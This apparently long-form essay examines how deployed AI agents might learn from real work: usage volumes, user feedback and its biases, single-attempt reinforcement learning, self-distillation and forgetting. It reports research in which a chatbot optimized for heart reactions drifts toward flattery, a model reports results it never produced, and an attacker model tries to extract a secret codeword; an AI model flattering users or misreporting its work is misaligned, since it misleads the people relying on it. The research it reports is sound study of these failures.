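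The ratio implies 3,100 agent-workdays each working day for every thousand people in OpenAI's research organisation. At that rate, a thousand people would accumulate 4,096 agent-workdays in less than one and a half working days. An agent-workday may contain dozens of small jobs or part of a large one, so these figures measure the amount of work, not the number of attempts.

The data rights are also much simpler than for customers' work, because the company owns most of the code. The company can ask the researcher whether the result was good, and it can sometimes save the starting state and have the agent attempt the same task another fifteen times. Those repeats would be ordinary rollouts at the usual cost, but on a task that somebody needed done.

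The company itself pays for the inference, and Anthropic counts this cost as research and development. The company gets the work as well as the trajectories, so the data can still be cheap, but it is rather narrow. In OpenAI's breakdown, research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring of experiments had grown noticeably by August, while high-level planning remained a tiny share. Such data would suit Forethought's plan to automate AI research first, but it would do much less for Patel's biologist, who needs an agent that can read one laboratory's slides.

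### How much of it is long, hard or new

There is less to learn from deployment than token counts suggest. Gergely reports that when Cursor's figures include stored context, 90% of tokens are re-reads of material the agent has already processed and 0.6% are new output. If Steinberger's 603 billion tokens had the same mix, his agents would have written about 3.6 billion of them. Much of their work was also repetitive, such as reviewing code changes, scanning for security holes and finding duplicate bug reports.

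Usage is also concentrated, with the top 10% of Cursor users consuming nearly two-thirds of all tokens. The median user generates about 700 lines of code a week, while the top 1% generate 30,000 to 40,000. Gergely asks whether these heavy users are building more new software or just increasing their token counts to climb a leaderboard. Either way, a model that learned equally from every token would mostly learn their habits.

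Tasks seem to be getting larger. Cursor says the median size of a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review, has more than doubled since the first week of January. At OpenAI, agents' success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Trajectories from these tasks can be useful because they show where the agent needed help, but they aren't evidence that it could have finished alone. OpenAI also leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes, so its success rates don't show how many long tasks produce a usable signal.

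People also probably give an agent the jobs they expect it to manage. A training team can choose tasks that the model passes about half the time, because comparing attempts at those tasks teaches it the most. Live traffic is likely to contain many tasks that the model would pass every time, and each of those takes as much logging and processing as any other task. People may not give the agent their hardest work until it is good enough for them to trust it.

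### Waiting for the result

Having more customers doesn't make slow results arrive sooner. If an agent plans a sales campaign and the sales figures come in after a month, a thousand agents will produce a thousand results after a month. This is better than one result, but if each round of learning must build on the last, there is time for only twelve rounds a year. A hundred rounds, as in the training run by Golubev and colleagues, would take more than eight years.

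Staggering the campaigns would give the developer some results every day, but those results would come from an old model. Baronio and colleagues measure this staleness by counting the updates between the start of a rollout and its use in training. If the developer released a new version every five hours, as Cursor does with its coding agent, it would release 144 versions before a month-long campaign produced its first result.

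Some long tasks will speed up. An agent may do a month of a programmer's work in a few hours, and faster chips can shorten that further. But faster agents and chips cannot make a customer reply sooner, or bring forward a court date or an election. Unless someone can simulate these events, the developer has to wait for them, although it needn't keep a training cluster idle in the meantime.

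## What real work reveals about success and failure

Once an agent is released, its developer has to judge most attempts by what happens afterwards. A programmer who asked for a bug fix might click a thumbs-up or edit the patch. Their company's tests might pass, and a colleague might merge the change into the shared code. Months later, a customer who had complained about the bug might renew a contract. These outcome signals come from different sources, and the source largely determines how often a signal arrives and what it misses.

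Two studies by Meta researchers indicate how often users react to chatbot replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) found that about 0.1% of replies from the Meta AI chatbot received a heart reaction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again with a correction, clarification or complaint. Another 4.8% repeated the request unchanged, and 1.25% expressed praise.

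| Signal | Frequency | Delay | Noise | What it fails to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ratings (thumbs, hearts) | About 1 reply in 1,000 for hearts at Meta | Seconds to minutes | Tone and mood sway them | Errors the user hasn't noticed; users who leave silently |
| What the user does next (accepts, edits, repeats, gives up) | Over a quarter of WildChat messages contain feedback | Minutes to hours | Users change their minds, and a new request can look like a complaint | Faults in work that users accept unread |
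| Checks built into the work (tests, merged code, closed tickets) | Common in programming, patchy elsewhere | Minutes to weeks | Flawed tests, busy reviewers, colleagues' repairs | Anything the check doesn't cover, including whether anyone needed the work |
| Distant results (revenue, a court ruling) | Perhaps one per project or case | Weeks to years | Markets, opponents, other people's work, luck | Which of the agent's actions mattered |

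### Ratings

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back. Users who hearted a ten-percentage-point higher share of their first day's replies had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. People who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often, so this doesn't show that earning hearts makes people stay.

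The team trained a model on a million labelled replies to predict which would receive a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the real rate of hearts, so rare ratings can be quite predictable in aggregate. The team then optimized two chatbots for the predictor's score, one moderately and one aggressively, and tested them on live users. The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts and the aggressive one 28% more.

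Detecting the smaller gain took a lot of traffic. With a million prompts for each version, the rates correspond to about 1,000 hearts for the original chatbot and 1,097 for the moderate one, a difference that was barely statistically significant. A company with a few thousand users would have too little traffic to detect it.

Hearts were also better evidence of warmth than of accuracy. The predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often react at the end of a chat. The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also began saying goodbye for no reason, an early sign of the flattery and manipulation that such rewards can encourage.

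### Corrections and complaints

A developer can learn from a written complaint what was wrong with a response. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, some from WildChat and the rest from LMSYS, where people were mostly comparing models. From the fifth turn onwards, 85 of 86 messages in WildChat and 24 of 25 in LMSYS contained feedback. Little of it was praise, and praise didn't reliably show that the model had responded well. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, since some users thank a model for doing what it should have refused to do.

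GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, caught only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models probably do better.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, with or without showing it the complaint, and fine-tuned two small models on the results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the complaints often helped. Vicuna, one of the small models, scored 6.86 out of 10 after training on WildChat answers that took the complaint into account, and 6.38 after training on answers that didn't. On WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests, training on the answers that took the complaint into account lowered Vicuna's score from 26.0 to 23.4, while training on the others raised it to 28.0. One explanation they suggest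 is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows instructions less closely.

Jin and colleagues had more success with similar data. They had a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights rewrite its answers in response to users' complaints, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. A judge model standing in for the user chose the trained model's answers over ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the untrained model. Training on rewrites made without the complaints reached 46.3%, so the complaints added only 5.7 of the 19.5 points. Filtering out bad rewrites mattered more, since in a separate comparison the gain was 23.4 points when a reward model (a model trained to score answers) did this and 2.5 points without filtering.

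Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such results undervalue complaints. They planted errors in good answers 2,000 times. One kind of error removed a crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to deleting inactive accounts. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the answers when told only to improve them, and 95.6% when it also received a message explaining the fix. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 42.7% to 77.9%. With 1,000 complaints from real conversations, Gemini's rate rose from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

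A message that only said the answer was wrong helped less than the full explanation, adding 3.4 points for Gemini instead of 9.3. Karanam makes a similar distinction in *Continual Learning*, a talk about the platform his company Trajectory sells. He trusts corrections that show the right result, whereas a thumbs-down or an abandoned session only shows that something failed.

Even a clear complaint may apply only to the person who made it. In the real conversations, a model judged that only 47.9% of complaints should change the answer for other people who ask the same question. Someone who requests a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan hasn't found a fault in the recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repaired answers on the spot but didn't train a model on the repaired answers. Their experiment shows that complaints contain usable information, but not that a model can learn from it without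 the losses Liu and colleagues measured.

### From accepted code to software that people use

Programming provides evidence of success or failure even when nobody comments on the work. *SWE-chat* (2026) links recorded sessions with coding agents to the code that developers later saved, and records which lines the agent wrote. By September 2026 it contained more than 229,000 user prompts from over 700 projects. All come from open-source developers who agreed to share their sessions, so the data can't show how often private company work leaves a usable signal.

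Some of these signals are easier to learn from than others. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) compares two critics, models that predict how an agent's work will turn out. One learned to predict whether a proposed change would be merged, and the other how much of the agent's code would survive in the final version. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the survival critic scored 0.69 and the merge critic 0.58. A merge decision applies to all of the work at once, and it may depend on whether a reviewer had time. The scores suggest that code survival depends more on what the agent did than merging does, but they don't prove that survival is the better measure of quality, since each critic predicted a different target.

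Code can also survive because nobody looked at it. Karanam observes that people who use coding agents tend to accept everything, then discover five commits (saved sets of changes) later that something broke. A developer that recorded only the acceptance would count the faulty edit as a success.

In shopping, a commercial result such as a purchase can come soon enough to train on. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that training on purchases improved an agent's recommendations, while training on shoppers' comments made it better at handling their objections.

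In most work, more steps separate the first signal from the final result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone increased commits by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%.

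The 180% rise in commits includes agents that work alone, but the 30% rise in releases does not. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan article, that the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases because such agents cannot release software. Without them, commits still rose by 140%. The drop from code written to software released is steepest for agents that work alongside the developer, which raised lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and releases by 20%.

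Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The data cannot show whether the extra apps were worse or whether people hadn't discovered them yet.

The extra code may still have been good. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between commits and releases to steps that still depend on people, such as review. A correct bug fix may wait weeks for a reviewer, or end up in an app that nobody wants. But measuring an agent's contribution in commits would greatly overestimate it. Downloads would also be a poor reward, because they depend so little on any one fix. It seems more sensible to train on the nearer signals and occasionally use the distant ones to check that the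 nearer ones still predict something worthwhile. Even that is hard because, as Han and colleagues caution, long-term signals such as whether users return can be much more difficult to model than reactions to a particular reply.

### Who leaves feedback

People who rate an agent's work are not a random sample of its users. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 sessions and satisfies the user in 8,000 of them. One satisfied user in a hundred leaves a rating, as does one annoyed user in ten. The developer receives 80 good ratings and 200 bad ones, which makes the satisfaction rate look like 29% when it is really 80%. In general,

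observed share = q·a / (q·a + (1 − q)·b)

where q is the true share of satisfied users, a is the proportion of them who leave ratings, and b is the proportion of annoyed users who do. A developer who knew that b was ten times a could multiply the good ratings by ten and recover the right answer. But ratings alone don't reveal that ratio. The developer would have to ask a random sample of users, including those who normally say nothing.

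If the bias stayed the same, the developer could still compare versions. But suppose the next version satisfies only 7,500 users, and annoyed users have grown so tired of complaining that one in twenty leaves a rating. The developer now receives 75 good ratings and 125 bad ones. The share of good ratings rises from 29% to 38%, although the new version is worse.

Gaps this large do occur. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose quality was 34% according to raw feedback and 83% after correction. The paper builds on post-stratification, which estimates quality separately for different groups and weights each group by its true size. This helps if, for example, coding sessions attract more ratings than requests for recipes. Post-stratification alone wouldn't correct the bias in the example above, where satisfaction itself determines who responds.

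Satisfied users can complain too. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) examined two product surveys and found that many people who gave high overall scores also left negative comments, probably because they wanted a particular fault fixed. Comments are therefore a bad measure of average quality, but they may be a good source of things to improve.

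Users also choose which tasks to delegate. Karanam describes people who try something at the edge of a product's ability, see it fail and stop asking. The developer then loses evidence about the tasks the agent most needs to learn, and the success rate rises even though the agent hasn't learned anything. An improvement can also lower the success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and users assign equal numbers of each, so its overall rate is 65%. A better version succeeds at 95% and 50%, so users trust it with more hard tasks. If those grow to four-fifths of the total, the overall rate falls to 59%.

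### Whether longer tasks bring clearer feedback

Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback. They report that Cursor's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, and they think responses could come every few hours or less often. If a user reacted every four hours instead of every ten minutes, an eight-hour day would produce two reactions instead of 48, and the model would have to learn 24 times as much from each to make up the difference.

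Feedback becomes scarce when the agent works unattended, not simply when the interaction is long. The late turns in WildChat were full of feedback because a person was steering throughout.

Jackson and colleagues give no measurements to support the claim about clarity. It is plausible in one respect, because an edit that looks wrong halfway through may be a reasonable step towards a good result, and a user who sees only the result won't penalize it. But finished work is also bigger and harder to check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that comparing pairs of chatbot answers was prohibitively difficult for people, partly because the answers were so long. A day's worth of code would be even harder to judge, although the user could at least run it.

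A verdict on the whole job also makes credit assignment harder, because after a day of unattended work the fault could be in almost any step. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, classifies pushback as correcting, rejecting, interrupting or redirecting the agent, and its instructions allow for pushback against something the agent did in an earlier turn. Liu and colleagues assumed that complaints were about the latest answer, which they list as a limitation of their study.

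With longer tasks, developers will probably have better evidence of whether the job got done but worse evidence of why it failed. In the planted-error experiment, telling Gemini how to fix an error helped it nearly three times as much as telling it that one existed, which suggests that the explanation matters a great deal. Developers may learn more by asking users for a sentence about what went wrong than by waiting for them to judge a larger piece of work.

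### Grades written by a model

When a session ends without any useful reaction, as many will, a developer could have another model read the record and grade the work. Automatic grading can help, as it did when Jin and colleagues used a reward model to filter rewrites. Ten people who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them also preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time, so the improvement didn't appear only in other models' grades.

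Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied harder cases, selecting real complaints about problems that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only when it saw the complaint. They then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the fixed and unfixed answers. It preferred the fixed answer only 34% of the time, compared with 54% for pairs written by Qwen3-8B. Further analysis suggested a bias towards stylistic changes over content corrections.

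The figures for real complaints are unreliable because the automatic check that decided which answers were fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators. The check agreed strongly with them on planted errors, but even there the judge preferred the fixed answer in only 54.6% of Gemini's pairs, compared with 80.9% of Qwen's. The judge could detect the errors, since it chose the correct answer at least 96.6% of the time when two answers were almost identical except for the planted error.

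The difference between the Gemini and Qwen pairs matters for anyone training a leading model. Models seem to have trouble recognising the solution to a problem they couldn't solve themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's answers, it was right 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix unaided and 72.2% on those it could fix only with help. A larger model can grade a small one, but a company training the strongest model in the world has no stronger grader, and it needs grades most for tasks that its model can barely do.

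Graders may also favour work that resembles their own. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compares feedback from teaching assistants with feedback from a language model, and reports that the model scored its own feedback higher, and the teaching assistants' feedback lower, than human raters did.

Better evidence should make a grader more reliable. *SWE-WhatIf* breaks the user's request into separate clauses and shows its judge both the code changes and what the agent said, so a confident summary is less likely to pass for finished work. A developer could add test results or the user's later corrections. But a grader that has read the user's correction is mostly interpreting the user's judgment, which is easier than judging the work itself. In the case of Patel's biologist, a model that cannot tell a macrophage from a lookalike is unlikely to notice when another model confuses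 them, and the biologist's correction may be the only evidence of the mistake.

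## Updating weights from attempts that cannot be repeated

One grade on a live attempt, even a reliable one, isn't enough to tell whether the agent did better than usual. If an agent fixes a bug on its first try, it may have done something worth reinforcing, or the bug may be one it nearly always fixes. In simulation, the trainer finds out by running the task several more times, but after release the trainer needs a substitute for those extra attempts.

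### The price of a single try

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on easy tasks and 10% of the time on hard ones, and half of its tasks are easy. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the overall average is 0.5. A trainer that compares every attempt with that average gives a success on an easy task an advantage of +0.5, even though success was the expected result. If it used the average for that task, 0.9, the advantage would be only +0.1.

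For a task that succeeds with probability p, and a standard of comparison b, the average squared advantage is:

E[(R − b)²] = p(1 − p) + (p − b)²

R is the attempt's reward. The term p(1 − p) comes from luck, and (p − b)² comes from the difference between the standard b and the task's own average p. Using each task's own average as the standard gives 0.09 for both easy and hard tasks, while using the overall average gives 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so a trainer that uses the overall average needs about 2.8 times as many attempts for an equally steady update.

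The extra noise doesn't bias the weight updates. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) gives the standard proof that subtracting any number that depends only on the task leaves the gradient correct on average. The factor of 2.8 is approximate because some attempts move the weights more than others and so add more noise.

Repeated attempts don't remove all the noise either, since the trainer has to estimate each task's average from a few results. With ten attempts at a task, comparing each with the average of the other nine gives a variance of 0.10, instead of 0.09 if the true average were known. With two attempts, the variance is 0.18. Larger groups give better estimates but leave room for fewer tasks in an update of the same size. *Le Critique* (2026) calculates that for a task with a 50% chance of success, going from 8 attempts to 16 reduces the typical error in the estimated average from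 0.19 to 0.13 but halves the number of different tasks.

Having only single attempts is therefore less of a handicap when data are plentiful. A developer with 90,000 live attempts a day can still train an agent if learning this way takes three times as many attempts. The increase is a bigger problem for an agent meant to learn one laboratory's way of preparing slides, because the laboratory may produce only a few dozen attempts a week.

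### Predicting the result

The trainer can recover much of what is lost by predicting how likely each attempt is to succeed. It trains a second model, often called a critic or value function, on past requests and their results. The critic can learn from different tasks, so it doesn't need repeated attempts at any one of them. It might learn, for example, that requests containing a full error log usually succeed and that requests to speed up a program usually fail. Its prediction replaces b in the formula.

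| Standard of comparison | Noise | Attempts needed, relative to the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's true average | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| Average of nine other attempts at the task | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Good critic (predicts 0.8 for easy tasks, 0.2 for hard) | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Weak critic (predicts 0.6 and 0.4) | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| One overall average | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| Misleading critic (predicts 0.4 and 0.6) | 0.34 | 3.8 |

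A critic can also update its prediction during an attempt. If its estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.3 after an edit, the drop is some evidence that the edit was a mistake. A single score at the end could not provide that evidence.

Training a good critic is the hard part. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as notoriously unstable and compute-intensive, since the critic is typically as large as the model. *Le Critique* identifies a poorly trained critic as the main limitation of the approach. In deployment, the critic's estimates must also track the model's chances of success, which change with every update.

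### The model as its own teacher

On-policy self-distillation avoids comparing attempts altogether. It compares two sets of predictions about the same attempt, one made with extra information and one without. Suppose, as before, that a project's tests run only with a certain setting switched on, and that the agent discovers this after several failed commands. The trainer could then proceed as follows:

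1. The system saves the request, x, and the agent's output, y.
2. It also saves the feedback, f, which could be an error message, the developer's correction or the rest of the session.
3. The trainer runs the model over y again with f in the context. In this role the model is the teacher. It writes nothing new, but gives a probability for every possible next token at each point in the agent's output.
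4. The trainer collects the same probabilities from the model without f. In this role the model is the student.
5. The trainer adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The teacher will probably favour a command that includes the setting at the point where the agent ran the tests without it. After enough training, the student should favour that command too, even without the session in its context.

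Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as:

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y<ₜ, θ) ‖ p(· | x, f, y<ₜ) )

Here y<ₜ is everything the agent wrote before token t, and the sum runs over all the tokens in its output. KL measures the gap between two sets of probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

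The sum runs over every possible next token v, and the gap is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probability to each one. The trainer holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during each update, because otherwise it could also close the gap by training the teacher to ignore the feedback.

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model includes n by ending the range at n + 1, and the feedback says that n should be left out. When the model scores its answer again with the feedback in context, its probabilities change mainly at the mistake. Suppose the student (the model without the feedback) gave "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1, and the teacher (the model with the feedback) reverses those figures. That token adds about 1.76 to the loss, and tokens on which the two agree add nothing.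 A trainer with only a failing score would have penalized every token in the function, including the correct ones.

This is why people call the signal dense. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method's use in mathematics, Robert and Qader (2026) note that an output of 1,024 tokens from a model with a vocabulary of about 150,000 yields roughly 150 million pairs of probabilities to compare, whereas RL assigns the whole output one reward. Most of those comparisons carry little information, and Hübotter and colleagues keep only the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position.

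The denser signal can reduce the number of attempts needed. On competitive programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved form of group-based RL, and it matched the RL model's final score with a quarter of the attempts. But they sampled several attempts at each problem, and the teacher could use a successful one when judging the failures, whereas a user's single request provides no such example.

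Each update also takes more computation. Robert and Qader cite a comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model in which a self-distillation step took 20.6 seconds and a group-based RL step took 11.2. In simulated practice, self-distillation makes up for this by needing fewer and shorter attempts. That saving matters less in deployment, where customers have already paid for the attempts.

### When the teacher misleads

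The teacher scores only what the agent wrote, and after an early mistake much of that may not be worth scoring. Suppose the agent edits the wrong file at step 5 of a 60-step session. The teacher can mark the edit as a mistake, but for the remaining steps it has to predict how to continue from a situation it would have avoided. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, call this prefix failure. They revise the attempt under the teacher's guidance before training on it. *Pass the Baton* (2026) lists other remedies, such as discarding everything after a fixed length or having the agent and teacher take turns writing.

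Patel thinks rewriting should fix the problem, and it may in mathematics, where the model writes the entire solution. But an agent's session also contains replies from tools and people, and changing step 5 would have changed those replies. The trainer would need a snapshot of the customer's system to find out how the replies would have differed, or another model to guess. The teacher's disagreements aren't always useful even before the attempt goes wrong. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) finds that many large disagreements are false alarms, and that correcting a single token often doesn't change where the reasoning goes.

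Hints can also leak the answer. If the feedback includes the fault's location, such as the billing module, the teacher will favour opening that module immediately. The student may learn to do the same without learning how to find a fault. *DOPD* (2026) calls the teacher's apparent superiority in such cases a "privilege illusion", because it comes from extra information rather than a skill the student could acquire.

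*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) shows how this can happen in agent tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, some hints included the actions from a successful attempt. Models sometimes started with the last of those actions, skipping the steps that made it possible. With one type of hint, a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 7 to 11 percentage points less often when it did this than in its other attempts at the same task. In simulated retail customer service, the model sometimes reported a result that it hadn't produced. These tests placed the hint in the model's own prompt, so they show how a teacher might go wrong but don't measure how much of the error a student would pick up.

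Students do pick up some habits that make sense only with the hint. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found that their trained models sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly solved this. Students may also lose the habit of checking their work, which would be harder to notice. A teacher that has seen the answer has less need to check, and *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that the method can suppress verification and self-correction in models that reason at length. Robert and Qader report losses of up to 17% on such models. Verification and self-correction matter more for an agent that works unattended for a day than for a chatbot.

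The teacher may also have learned the wrong lesson. Because self-distillation requires no score, nothing checks whether the feedback made the teacher better. A developer's correction may be mistaken, or it may be right for one project and wrong for others. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel argues that self-distillation extracts only the knowledge needed to achieve the same result and leaves the rest of the model alone. But *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the standard loss treats the teacher as the complete solution at every token and pulls the student all the way towards it. The loss therefore doesn't separate the useful lesson from the teacher's other habits. *iSDFT* proposes making the strength of this pull adjustable.

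When training improves a model, the hint may not be the reason. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites studies in which models improved although the teacher was not given a solution to the problem at hand. Jin and colleagues' chatbot likewise got most of its improvement from rewrites made without the users' complaints. A developer checking whether its model is learning from customers needs to run the same training with irrelevant feedback and compare the results.

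### Two experiments with small models

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026) tested learning from attempts that the trainer could not rerun. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, had to follow rules in its instructions, such as keeping a codeword secret, while another model tried to make it break them. In each of 100 scenarios, split into five batches of 20, the attacker could make up to three attempts and adjusted its approach after each one. A program checked every response, and Qwen3-8B trained on the results while it continued to respond.

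The untrained model resisted 27.2% of the attacks. After all five batches, self-distillation had raised this to 75.2%, RL with a critic to 49.0%, and RL without a critic to 43.9%. Results without a critic varied so much between runs that the critic's advantage is uncertain. Putting records of earlier attacks in the context window gave a rate of 24.1%.

These final scores include scenarios the model trained on. On batches the model had not yet seen, self-distillation still made a large gain from at most 300 responses. It averaged 61.2%, compared with 37.6% for RL with a critic and 28.3% for putting the records in context.

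Much of the gain came from replay, which means saving attempts and training on them repeatedly. The system could use an attempt for up to 50 updates, correcting for differences between the current model and the older version that produced it. When it discarded attempts after one update, self-distillation reached only 45.3%. RL without a critic improved with up to 25 updates per attempt and collapsed at 50. A model can therefore learn many times from an attempt that happens only once, but the limit depends on the method.

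The task suited self-distillation unusually well. A program could check each response against the rules, and whenever the model broke one, it received feedback that the user's message was an attack and that its own instructions took priority. That advice applied to all 100 scenarios. In most offices, no single lesson improves every task, and few offices supply a correct verdict within a minute.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use by training an agent on whatever follows each of its actions, such as a user's reply or a command's output. A judge model votes on whether the action went well. It also turns any correction in the reply into a short hint for the teacher. The trainer adds an RL loss based on the votes to a self-distillation loss based on the hints. A reply such as "thanks, looks good" contributes only to the RL loss.

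Their main test used a 4-billion-parameter model and three simulated users, each with a different preference. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly remarks. Each session involved one school mathematics problem, and the user's opening message never mentioned the preference. Learning counted as complete once the agent's first response satisfied the preference in three consecutive sessions.

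| Method | Sessions needed, one model for all three users | Sessions needed, separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| RL and self-distillation | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| RL alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Self-distillation alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored notes) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored notes) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Self-distillation alone was the slowest method here, although it was the fastest in the tests by Fallah and colleagues. The most likely reason is that less feedback was available here. Every attempt in *CLaaS* came with an explanation, whereas Wang and colleagues could use self-distillation only when a user's reply contained a usable correction. The choice of hint also mattered. With a 32-billion-parameter model, training took 12.5 sessions on average when they chose the hint for which the teacher's likely words best matched the student's. It took 16.1 when they chose a hint at random,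 which was slightly worse than RL alone.

Weight updates can teach some things from ten sessions, which is very little data compared with the 400 million daily requests behind Cursor's autocomplete. But a person would have understood "please don't use bold text" the first time. Updating weights also had no real advantage over notes when each user had a separate model, the arrangement most like learning one person's job. The larger model learned no faster than the small one.

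Wang and colleagues also trained agents to use terminals and graphical interfaces, with limits of 10 to 30 steps per task. The trainer ran every task eight times, so these results provide little evidence about learning from single attempts. The researchers scored the graphical agent on tasks from its training set, and judging each step as well as the final result raised its score only from 0.31 to 0.33.

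### Practising in copies and simulations

An agent that can't repeat a customer's task may be able to practise similar ones. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe ACuRL, a method for doing this with ordinary software. The agent first explores a program and opens sample documents. GPT-5 then uses records of that exploration to write 256 practice tasks, and the agent attempts each one several times in fresh copies of the program. After each round, GPT-5 makes the mastered tasks harder and breaks the hardest tasks into parts. People checked 144 of the tasks and judged 94% of them valid.

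GPT-5-mini graded the attempts, and its grades matched those of human judges on 93.7% of a sample. It also compared the program's state before and after each attempt, so the grade didn't depend only on what appeared on the screen.

The agents had 7 or 8 billion parameters and practised with six programs, including office software, an email client and an astronomy viewer. Xue and colleagues then tested them on existing benchmark tasks, using the benchmarks' own success criteria. Scores on the program an agent had trained on rose by 3 to 29 percentage points. UI-TARS, the 7-billion-parameter agent, went from 31.1% to 40.7% on presentation software, but only from 6.5% to 9.0% on spreadsheets. The agents needed new tasks in each round. When the presentation agent trained for three times as long on the first round's tasks, it overfitted to them and its score fell from 34.2% to 32.6%. An agent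 that replayed a few weeks of work from one office could overfit in the same way.

ACuRL works because software can be copied, although starting a fresh set of copies took 5 to 10 minutes. It would help an agent adapt to a new version of a company's accounting program, but not to the manager who approves the accounts, who can't be copied. Patel's "dreaming", in which the model practises in simulations that it builds itself, would let the agent practise with a simulated manager too. He imagines starting it with a command that uses a huge amount of computing power, and he thinks it could become a new way to scale models alongside pretraining and RL.

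Nobody has shown that this kind of rehearsal works for office jobs. The model would have to predict how a manager reacts to requests it has never made, and if the prediction were wrong, thousands of rehearsals would train it to handle reactions the real manager wouldn't have. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a more modest option that researchers have begun to explore, in which a model writes out further inferences from what it has read and then trains on them. That could help a model connect facts it already has, but it could not reveal how someone will respond.

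### Keeping what the model already knows

A weight update can damage abilities unrelated to the new lesson. Researchers noticed this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in early neural networks, which lost an old task when they trained on a new one. A network uses the same weights for all its tasks, so an adjustment that helps with one may hurt another. An update can also weaken what a model learned in safety training.

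Replay, one of the oldest remedies, mixes old examples with the new ones, so an update that damages an old task increases the loss and training corrects it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* compares this to a theory of human memory in which the hippocampus stores events quickly and the cortex absorbs them gradually, mixed with other experiences. For a deployed model, replay requires the developer to keep old examples, some of which may belong to customers.

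Another option is to limit what an update can change. Fallah and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights. They cite earlier work showing that training such an adapter causes less forgetting than full training, but also less learning. Switching off the adapter restores the original model, but lessons can still interfere with one another inside the adapter. RL seems to limit its changes somewhat even without this restriction. In ACuRL, about 80% of the weights barely changed, although training could have changed all of them.

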